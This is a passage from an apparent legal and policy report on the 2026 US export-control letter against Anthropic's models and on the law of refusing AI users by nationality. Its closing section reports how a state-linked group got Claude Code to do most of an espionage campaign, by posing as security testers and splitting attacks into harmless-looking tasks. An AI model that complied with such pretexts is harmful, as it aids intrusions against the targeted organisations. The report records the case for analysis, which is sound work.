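| German citizen on a work visa | Germany | Germany |
| Russian citizen who later also became Israeli | Israel | Russia and Israel |
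| Former Chinese citizen, now Canadian, who later became a permanent resident of Japan | Japan | China, Canada and Japan |

Under the Commerce rule, an engineer who left Russia and became an Israeli citizen usually counts as Israeli, not Russian. This made no difference in June 2026, because the licence requirement applied to every foreign country.

### The legal basis of the letter

The bureau usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can act much faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for certain exports. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or wait for comments first. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although those departments review export licence applications. The bureau has used such letters to restrict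 Nvidia's chip sales to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, the first of which was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows an is-informed letter for any item under the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries or support their work on weapons and other military equipment. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea.

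Russian military intelligence would plausibly like to use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk has some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. That includes people with no apparent link to Russian intelligence, such as a dentist in Lisbon who asks Fable 5 to tidy up an invoice. The government could reply that spies may pose as such users, but they could just as well pose as Americans.

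Applying for a licence would probably not have helped Anthropic much, because the bureau reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible when the customer is an intelligence service, but much less so when it is a bank in Toronto.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Secretary place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text, as LegalFix reproduces it, expressly mentions telling a person that they need a licence, which supports the government's decision to use a letter.

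However, those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, several departments must work together to identify such technology. They must consider what other countries are developing and how well controls would work, and include a period for public comment. When setting the level of control, the Secretary must also consider the end users and the lists of restricted countries.

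The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through this process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and if not, why it could skip it. Kessler's answer in July, that is-informed letters need no interagency review, explains how the bureau normally sends letters, but not how these models became an identified technology. The more natural reading of the law is that public comments come when the government identifies a technology, and that it can then control particular products quickly. The government might argue instead that an interim control is pointless if it has to wait for comments.

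### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even if both provisions apply, they only let the government restrict exports and transfers. If someone in Canada sends a question to a server in Virginia and gets a reply, it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported its model.

The model's weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein considers them the actual technology, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. But ordinary users never see the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on weights alone would not have affected the public, but it would have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

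The government can restrict ordinary users only if it shows that answering their questions releases the model's technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user's prompt and the model's reply do not reveal the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

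In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also took the view that using software in the cloud isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. An agency may change its interpretation, but American courts expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons, especially when businesses have relied on the old one.

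Members of Congress seem to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the regulations. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau needs more authority to do this. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and only the House had voted for this one.

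The government's best argument is that a model's answers can be controlled "technology", a term that includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. Those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. If Mythos 5 wrote working attack code for a user in Minsk, that information would clearly have left the United States. It shouldn't matter that a machine wrote it, since an American engineer who emailed the same code might need a licence.

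This theory avoids the problem of release, but it covers only dangerous answers, which most people don't ask for. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too poor to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed. The letter also required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning particular outputs. Mayer Brown adds that the letter didn't identify which controlled items the models were supposed to help people develop or use.

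A second argument relies on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, giving the laboratory access is a bit like giving it the model. Anthropic's own accusations against Chinese laboratories lend this some weight. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. With a lot of work, programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Claude a controlled release.

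The analogy is good for users inside the United States but weaker for those abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending a program overseas is an ordinary export. But a user in Paris doesn't receive the program in any form, so the government still has to explain what Anthropic sent her.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for software that is already widely available. If letting someone use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole public on 9 June, and if it doesn't, the government had little basis for restricting use at all.

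The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an easy alternative. The Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services for Russia, which shows that US law can restrict remote services when Congress has given an agency the power to do so. But the sanctions statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

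On balance, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary users. The government could defend controls on model weights or attack code much more easily than a rule that stops a Canadian from using a chatbot.

### The lawsuit by an Anthropic customer

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government on 23 June in federal court in Washington, DC. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable's output is protected informational material. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

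The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, could have tested whether remote use is an export. A week later, the government lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and made a ruling less likely. Federal courts generally dismiss a case when there is nothing left to undo, but they can make an exception if the government stopped voluntarily and could easily resume. Legion would have a reasonable argument for the exception because the bureau still claims the power to send such letters.

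The same sequence of events could happen again. An 18-day order can disrupt a business and will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling, but also from good relations with the officials who could restore access. HSF Kramer advises companies in this position to consider negotiating, which may be faster than going to court.

### Would the research exclusion protect a university?

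Most of the thousands of foreign students and researchers at American universities can work without export licences because of an exclusion for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Technology from such research that the researchers intend to publish is not subject to the export regulations.

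The exclusion, which is the rule universities rely on most, doesn't cover controlled technology released to researchers for use in their work. Suppose a Brazilian postdoc in Michigan wants to use Fable 5 to study how proteins fold while the June order is in force. She may publish her results and discuss them with anyone. But if using the model counts as an export, Anthropic needs a licence before she can use it, however open her research is. She doesn't need the exclusion if using the model isn't an export. The exclusion would not restore her access in either case.

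If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, her American supervisor could have kept using the model and shown her the results. Sharing them is probably lawful when they are ordinary science meant for publication. It would be riskier if the model's answer contained controlled information, such as attack code, because a professor's request doesn't make that information fundamental research.

Universities could also lose the exclusion by trying to comply. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that the exclusion doesn't apply if a project accepts restrictions on citizenship for its research team. If a laboratory promised to keep foreigners off a project in return for access to a restricted model, the project's results might therefore become subject to export controls too. A cautious university lawyer would worry that even a rule about who may log in to one tool could count as such a restriction, though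 it is not quite the same as a rule about who may join the team.

It is less certain whether the exclusion covers research outside the United States. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that it doesn't, but the definition in the Commerce regulation contains no such limit. The university may be following the stricter weapons rules to be safe.

### How the government approved GPT-5.6 customers

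On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. The government had asked OpenAI to start with a limited release, and OpenAI agreed. The government didn't use export law this time. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies could use the model at first and the government had approved each one.

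OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to decide on individual customers. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that in practice it shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described this more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad who need them.

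CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone, which it did on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

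That is formally correct, since OpenAI was under no legal order. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight. Ball called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The selection was also harder to challenge than the order against Anthropic. Legion could sue over a letter that cited two laws, whereas a company that OpenAI left out in June would have had no decision to appeal and might not have known whether OpenAI or the government had rejected it.

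The two measures excluded different people. The June letter barred all foreigners from using Fable 5 but would in principle have let any American use it. In late June, the GPT-5.6 preview excluded nearly everyone who didn't work for one of the chosen companies, whatever their nationality, including independent American researchers, whom the export order was never meant to affect.

### The voluntary framework and what backs it

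The administration meant to replace these improvised measures with the June executive order's voluntary framework, which was due by 1 August according to Latham & Watkins. A developer offers its model for testing before release, and the government helps choose the first users. The process resembles the one used for GPT-5.6, except that the order limits early government access to 30 days and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

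Because the threshold is classified, customers can't work out in advance whether the next model will be available to everyone or only to organisations that officials approve, though a company can ask whether its own model is covered. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer implies that a developer who declines the voluntary tests might receive a letter like Anthropic's.

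The bureau's November rule on remote computing licenses data-centre chips, so it doesn't depend on the disputed idea that using a model is an export. The rule also abolished the classification for model weights, but the bureau could still send another is-informed letter, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item under the regulations, even one without its own classification.

Since October, organisations that want the highest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme have had to pass a review that the company carries out with the US government. So for the most sensitive models, the government has moved from a blanket test of nationality towards helping companies decide which organisations to trust.

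### China's draft draws the line elsewhere

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let people abroad use it through a website, an app or an API. For example, the company could use its servers in Hangzhou to answer questions from a hospital in São Paulo, but would need a licence to install the same model on the hospital's computers.

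The US bureau treated cloud software in much the same way until June 2026, counting it as an export to move the software abroad but not to use it from abroad. The Chinese ministry would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

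The Chinese approach is much easier for providers to follow, because they know where they have installed a model but often don't know who is using it. But it does less to stop misuse, since a foreign attacker could still get help from a restricted model through its website, and a competitor could still try to copy the model by collecting its answers. The American letter covered both risks in principle, but Anthropic could only comply by shutting out its American customers too.

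## Discrimination and privacy law on refusing users by nationality

If a government orders a provider to refuse someone, the provider can usually rely on the order as a defence, at least in that government's courts. It needs another justification if it refuses people on its own initiative. The large providers' written rules do not exclude individuals by citizenship, but some users say they lost their Claude accounts after showing a Russian or Chinese passport.

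No court in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union has ruled on whether a provider may refuse someone an AI model because of their nationality. Older cases about insurance, loans, jobs and flights suggest such a refusal would usually be unlawful in Britain, and in most of the United States if the user lives there. EU law protects fewer people, though some member states go further.

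### Foreign customers in the United States

The main US statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981 ("section 1981"), gives everyone within the country's jurisdiction the same right to make contracts as "white citizens". Congress added its protection for foreigners in 1870 to help Chinese immigrants in California, where state laws restricted their work and stopped them from testifying in court.

The case most like an AI provider's refusal is *Duane v. GEICO* (1994). In 1991, GEICO refused to insure the house of Vincent Duane, an Australian with permanent residence in the United States, because it had a policy of refusing home insurance to all non-citizens. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let his claim proceed under Section 1981. The Supreme Court had already applied that statute to racial discrimination by private businesses, and the appeals judges thought it would be strange if the words "all persons"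 protected Black customers but not foreign ones.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had earlier decided the opposite by seven votes to six in *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987). A bank had denied credit to a permanent resident partly because he wasn't a citizen. The majority held that Congress had meant to stop only states from discriminating against foreigners. They also worried that a defence contractor would otherwise have to let a Libyan or Iranian citizen design coding equipment, even if it doubted their loyalty. A provider that wanted to keep foreigners from using its cryptography or hacking tools would probably make a similar argument.

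In 1991, Congress amended the statute to protect people against "nongovernmental discrimination" as well. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), a case about a Jamaican citizen who lost his post in a New York trade union, the Second Circuit held that this wording covers private discrimination against non-citizens and supersedes the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. That is the natural reading of the wording, though the committee reports on the amendment discuss only race. The Supreme Court has never directly decided the question.

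Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, where the Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the court allowed a naturalised American to sue Meta for allegedly preferring cheaper foreign workers on visas. The majority read the statute's phrase "the same right" literally, so a company can't favour non-citizens over citizens either. One judge dissented, and Carrasco argues in *When Reconstruction Meets Globalization* that the majority treated an ambiguous statute as clear. But Meta did not dispute that the statute protects non-citizens. In February 2025, a San Francisco judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025).

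If Anthropic refused to sell a personal subscription to a Brazilian postdoc in Michigan because she wasn't American, she would have a good claim under most of these decisions. Her brother in São Paulo would not, because he is outside US jurisdiction. She might have no claim against Anthropic if she used her university's licence, since section 1981 only protects people who have, or want, rights under the contract. She would also have to prove that Anthropic refused her because of her citizenship and not, for instance, because she connected from an unsupported country.

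Section 1981 contains no written exception for security, so a provider acting without a government order couldn't simply argue that foreigners are riskier customers.

### Citizenship and national origin

US law distinguishes citizenship from national origin, the country that a person or their ancestors came from. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973). A clothing manufacturer in San Antonio refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza because she was a Mexican citizen. She sued under an employment law that bans discrimination by national origin but doesn't mention citizenship. She lost because the company hired Americans of Mexican descent, who made up more than 96% of its staff there.

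The court added that a citizenship rule still violates that law if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An employer that required citizenship from Mexican but not British applicants would therefore break the law.

Section 1981, by contrast, covers citizenship and race, including ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not national origin. This distinction would be hard to apply to a provider that refused Chinese citizens but accepted French ones. A Chinese citizen in Boston could argue that an American in her position would have got an account. The provider could reply that it serves most foreigners and refuses only those from one country, so the case is about national origin, which the statute doesn't cover. Her argument is probably stronger if the provider accepts Americans who were born in China, because its test is then citizenship.

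California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bans businesses from discriminating on grounds that include national origin, citizenship and immigration status, with an exception for immigration checks that federal law requires. In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's supreme court held that someone who visits a company's website intending to use its service, and finds that the terms exclude them, can sue without signing up. A citizenship rule in a chatbot's terms of service could therefore lead to claims from many Californians who never opened an account. The minimum award is $4,000 for each violation.

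### Universities that pass a restriction on

An AI provider may want a university that buys access for its staff and students to exclude people of some nationalities. The university then takes on much of the legal risk, because it is the one that turns people away. A clause in a commercial contract is not a legal requirement, so the university couldn't rely on it as a defence, as it might with an export order.

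Universities that receive federal money must also comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin. As in *Espinoza*, a rule based only on citizenship probably falls outside the ban, but refusing users by birthplace or surname would expose the university to discrimination claims. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The Justice Department removed rules on unintended effects from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

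State universities must also respect the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts are very sceptical of state rules that disadvantage permanent residents. They disagree about how much protection people on temporary visas get, a group that includes most foreign students and postdocs.

Universities sometimes go further than the law requires. In February 2015, the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced that it would stop admitting Iranian citizens to certain science and engineering programmes, citing US sanctions. It reversed the decision within two weeks, after consulting the State Department, and said it would draw up individual study plans instead.

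### Employees and export compliance

Companies also have to decide which of their own staff may use a restricted model. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, part of US immigration law, employers generally can't discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026) explains that the law protects citizens and people whose permission to work doesn't expire, such as permanent residents and refugees. An engineer on a temporary visa doesn't have this protection, though she may have a claim under 42 U.S.C. 1981. The ban has a narrow exception when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires an employer to consider citizenship.

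Employers often assume that export law triggers this exception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that export regulations contain no hiring rules. An employer may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to someone on a work visa, but it shouldn't restrict the job to US citizens for that reason. The department advises employers to:

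- check export status only for staff whose positions require work with controlled items
- tell those staff why they are being asked for documents
- keep this check, and the documents, separate from the form that every new employee completes to prove permission to work

Law firms' advice after the June order could easily lead a company to break these guidelines. Greenberg Traurig suggested mapping which users had access to the two models and whether any were foreign nationals. Baker McKenzie thought a company would benefit from knowing which of its US staff could keep using an affected model. If the whole company uses the controlled chatbot, following this advice might mean checking every employee. It would be safer to decide first who needs the model and check only those people.

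The Justice Department has penalised companies for mistakes of this kind. The National Law Review reported that General Motors had to stop requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. The department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes a Miami manufacturer that agreed in March 2026 to correct its incomplete description of who qualifies as a US person under export law.

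Immigration law's ban on discrimination covers hiring and firing but not working conditions. If Anthropic kept a foreign engineer on the payroll but took away her access to Mythos 5, she would have to bring her claim under section 1981, which since 1991 has covered all the terms and conditions of a contract.

Employers can also face legal action for favouring foreign workers. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations that it had preferred visa holders to American workers. The government alleged that OpenAI had kept certain jobs off its careers website and required paper applications for them (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations*).

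### Nationality as race in British law

In Great Britain (Northern Ireland has separate legislation), the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, so a claimant doesn't have to work out which of these the provider had in mind. Section 29 forbids anyone who provides a service to the public from refusing it because of race, whether or not they charge for it, so it should cover free chatbot accounts as well as paid ones.

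A provider can't justify direct discrimination by nationality with good intentions or accurate statistics. In 2004, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that British immigration officers at Prague airport had directly discriminated against Roma travellers by questioning them more sceptically than others. The officers knew that Roma were much more likely to claim asylum, but the judges objected that the officers had treated individuals according to a generalisation about their group. A provider that refused a Russian citizen in Leeds because Russians are more likely to work for Russian intelligence would face the same objection.

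One of the two relevant exceptions covers nationality discrimination that British legislation requires or a British minister has approved. The US Commerce Department's order would not have qualified. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans only, a British user in Leeds could have complained that her American flatmate still had access. Anthropic avoided this problem by switching the model off for everyone.

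The other exception allows anyone, including a company, to do what is proportionate to safeguard national security. A provider might succeed with this defence if it stopped a Russian citizen from testing tools for attacking power grids. It would find it much harder to defend a rule barring all Chinese citizens from a general chatbot, because it could block the dangerous answers instead.

British law could also affect ownership rules. In 2015, an employment appeal judge held that a company can itself claim discrimination if somebody treats it badly because of the protected characteristics of a person associated with it. A software firm in Manchester might therefore have a claim if a provider refused it because its owner was a Russian citizen. The claim would be weaker if the provider objected to the owner living in Moscow, since residence isn't nationality. The firm would also have to persuade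 a court that the Act applies to a provider based abroad.

### Gaps in European Union law

Three days after the June order, Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026) argued that citizenship had acquired a new function, "policing access to the future". The EU's main law against racial discrimination in services, the Race Equality Directive of 2000, offers little help to people refused because of their citizenship. It covers racial and ethnic origin but expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality.

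The directive doesn't necessarily cover birthplace either. To prevent money laundering, the Danish lender Jyske Finans asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for a passport or residence permit in addition to his driving licence, because the licence showed that he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. His Danish-born partner didn't have to provide one. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that this was not discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth alone doesn't establish someone's ethnicity. By that reasoning, the directive would probably let an AI provider ask for extra documents from people born in certain countries.

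Two other EU laws do mention nationality. The Services Directive of 2006 requires member states to stop businesses from putting discriminatory rules on nationality or residence into their general terms, unless objective criteria directly justify the difference. It mainly protects EU citizens and companies established in the EU. It covers other nationals only if they already have rights under EU law, for instance as long-term residents or relatives of an EU citizen, though member states may protect more people.

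The EU's 2018 geo-blocking regulation applies directly to businesses and covers most online services. It protects consumers who live in a member state, even if they are not EU citizens. A Chinese citizen in Munich could therefore argue that a provider may not refuse her a personal account because of her nationality. The provider might reply that EU rules on nationality were meant to make businesses treat EU citizens alike, which is how the Court of Justice has read the general ban on nationality discrimination in the EU treaties. The regulation's wording supports her argument, but no court has settled the question for AI services.

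Even if she is right, the regulation covers her only as a consumer, so it doesn't cover an account she opens for work, where the customer is her employer. If the employer is a Munich company with a parent in Shanghai, its place of establishment is Germany, so it isn't clear that refusing it because of its owner counts as discrimination under the regulation. The regulation doesn't protect her relatives in Shanghai.

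Since 2016, EU law has barred banks from discriminating by nationality against any consumer legally resident in the EU who applies for a payment account. No equivalent law exists for AI.

National laws differ on whether a business may refuse customers because of their nationality. In France, a business commits a crime if it refuses someone a service because they belong to a particular nation, and the person responsible faces up to three years in prison. In 2017, a Frankfurt court dismissed an Israeli citizen's claim against Kuwait Airways, which had refused to carry him because of his nationality. The court held that Germany's equality law covers ethnic origin but not citizenship. An appeal court upheld the result in 2018 because Kuwait would not have let him change planes there.

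In 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred Iranian citizens from certain nuclear sites and master's courses. The government had cited a UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, but the court found that the government hadn't adequately justified singling out all Iranian nationals. The case concerned a state rather than a company, but the government's argument about dangerous knowledge is the kind an AI provider would make.

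### A credential rule that mentions no country

A rule can discriminate without referring to nationality, even if the provider applies it to everyone. Suppose a provider lets researchers in Britain ask advanced virology questions only if they hold a biosafety certificate from a British or American training body. Of 200 British applicants, 160 hold one, so the provider refuses 20%. Of 50 Nigerian applicants, most of whom trained in Lagos, only 10 hold one, so it refuses 80%.

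British law calls this indirect discrimination. A Nigerian researcher without the certificate would have to show that the rule puts Nigerians at a particular disadvantage and that it disadvantages her too. She wouldn't have to explain why the rule disadvantages Nigerians. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a civil service test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often for reasons nobody had established.

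Unlike direct discrimination, indirect discrimination is lawful if the provider can prove that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing biological attacks is plainly a legitimate aim. The provider would then need evidence that certificate holders are safer users, and a good reason for not using a rule that excludes fewer people, such as accepting an equivalent Nigerian certificate or confirmation from the researcher's university. It would probably lose if it had never looked at Nigerian certificates. It could point out that it can't assess every training body in the world, but saving money isn't enough by itself to justify the rule.

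The same researcher would have a harder case in Germany or France under the EU directive. She would need to show that the provider's rule disadvantages an ethnic group, not just Nigerian citizens. If she did, the provider would have to prove that the rule was appropriate and necessary. In the United States, section 1981 wouldn't help her unless the provider had chosen the certificate in order to keep foreigners out.

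### Passports and face scans under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American providers that serve people in the EU, and Britain has kept a similar law. A provider needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds to collect a user's passport. The most plausible is its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, as long as users' interests don't outweigh it. A legal duty also counts, but only if it comes from EU or member state law. A US order to find out users' citizenship would not qualify, so the provider would have to rely on legitimate interests and show that the check was necessary.

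Face scans are subject to stricter rules. When software compares a selfie with a passport photo to identify someone, it processes biometric data, and companies generally need the person's explicit consent to do that. Consent must be freely given, so European regulators have advised companies that use face recognition to offer another way to verify identity at no extra cost. A provider that locks out users who won't take a selfie would have trouble showing that its users consented freely.

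The provider may collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. It must tell users how long it will keep their data, or how it decides. A provider that only needs to know whether a user is an adult would struggle to justify storing a full passport scan, since a service such as Yoti can return a simple pass or fail. A provider that collected driving licences to confirm names would generally need a new justification before using them to sort people by nationality.

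In 2023, Spain's data protection regulator fined the organiser of the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona, €200,000 over an entry system that used attendees' identity documents and face recognition. The organiser had not properly assessed the risks to attendees beforehand, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some states have strong rules. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before scanning someone's face, and lets people sue companies that don't. California classifies citizenship and immigration status as sensitive personal information, which gives residents some control over how companies use it.

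### Automated refusals and the right to reasons

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The rules are stricter if the decision relies on biometric data.

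A provider can't avoid these duties by leaving the check to a contractor. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making automated decisions when it produced scores on which lenders relied heavily. An identity company that returns a pass or a fail may also be making automated decisions if the AI provider always follows its result. Having a person just confirm the software's decision doesn't remove the duties either. An Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement.

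OpenAI's policy that nobody can manually override a failed verification would be hard to reconcile with these rights where they apply. Whether they apply depends on how much the refusal affects the user. Losing a chatbot that helps plan holidays is probably not enough. A freelance security tester who loses tools she needs for work has a much better argument, but no court has ruled on either situation.

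If the rights do apply, the user is also entitled to a meaningful explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how her data had led to the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the user's rights. A provider could use this procedure to keep its methods for detecting fake accounts confidential, but it couldn't refuse to explain altogether.

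In 2026, Britain gave companies more freedom to make automated decisions that don't involve biometric or other sensitive data. Companies must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them object and provide human review on request.

Users in the United States have fewer rights to an explanation. Lenders there must give reasons when they refuse credit, but no federal law requires an AI provider to explain why it refused an account. California has adopted rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and finance, but they don't cover access to an AI model as such. A refused user may have to sue for discrimination and learn the provider's reasons during the case.

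## How much misuse the checks prevent

A provider that has to defend a check in court needs evidence that the check prevents harm. Much of the public evidence comes from attacks that Anthropic caught and chose to disclose, so it reveals little about the attacks the company missed or the people its checks deterred. The disclosed cases still show fairly clearly that a check can work against one kind of misuse and fail against another.

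A lone attacker, such as a fraudster, needs only one account and usually doesn't want their real name on it, so an ID check may deter them. A state intelligence service can get around an ID check by finding people with genuine passports from supported countries, or by setting up a company in one. A laboratory trying to copy a model through distillation needs millions of answers and therefore many accounts, so raising the price of each account hurts it much more than it hurts a lone attacker.

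Providers also want to trace misuse afterwards. If an ID check fails to stop an attack, investigators can still use it to work out whom to look for, unless the attacker used somebody else's identity.

### Innocent users refused for each attacker stopped

Malicious users are rare, so even a country with unusually many of them will have far more innocent users.

Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. One country accounts for 2% of the users (200,000 people) and 40 of the malicious ones. Excluding that country would block about 5,000 innocent users for each malicious one (199,960 compared with 40), even though its users are about 33 times as likely to be malicious as users elsewhere.

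Some attackers will get round the check. If 70% of them do, it stops only 12, and the ratio rises to about 16,700 to one. Of the original 100 attackers, 88 still have access: 28 who evaded the check and 60 who were never in that country. The 12 it stops are probably the least capable. (Some innocent users would evade the check too, which would lower the ratio a little.)

Now suppose the provider checks the purpose of anyone who makes a high-risk request, such as asking for working attack code, instead of restricting the country. Over a year, 100,000 users make such requests, including 90 of the attackers. The provider wrongly turns away 10% of the legitimate users, and half of these attackers fool it.

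| | Country check, no evasion | Country check, 70% of attackers evade | Purpose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 40 | 12 | 45 |
| Attackers who still get what they want | 60 | 88 | 55 |
| Innocent users refused | 199,960 | 199,960 | 9,991 |
| Innocent users refused per attacker stopped | about 5,000 | about 16,700 | about 220 |
| What an innocent user loses | The whole model | The whole model | High-risk answers only |

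The purpose check does better mainly because it starts with a smaller group that contains most of the attackers. Even if it turned away every legitimate applicant and stopped only 12 attackers, it would refuse about 8,300 innocent users per attacker stopped, half as many as the country check would when attackers evade it. But attackers can avoid the purpose check by splitting a dangerous task into ordinary-looking requests. If 80 of the 90 attackers did so, and half of the other ten fooled the reviewers, the check would stop only five attackers.

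A check that blocks many innocent users for each attacker it stops can still be justified, because one attacker can do a lot of damage. If losing the model costs each innocent user $200, the country check, allowing for evasion, costs about $3.3 million per attacker stopped. That is worth paying to stop someone who would have shut down a hospital network, but not someone who would have written slightly better spam.

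### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented attack by a state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

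The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude complied until the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where appropriate.

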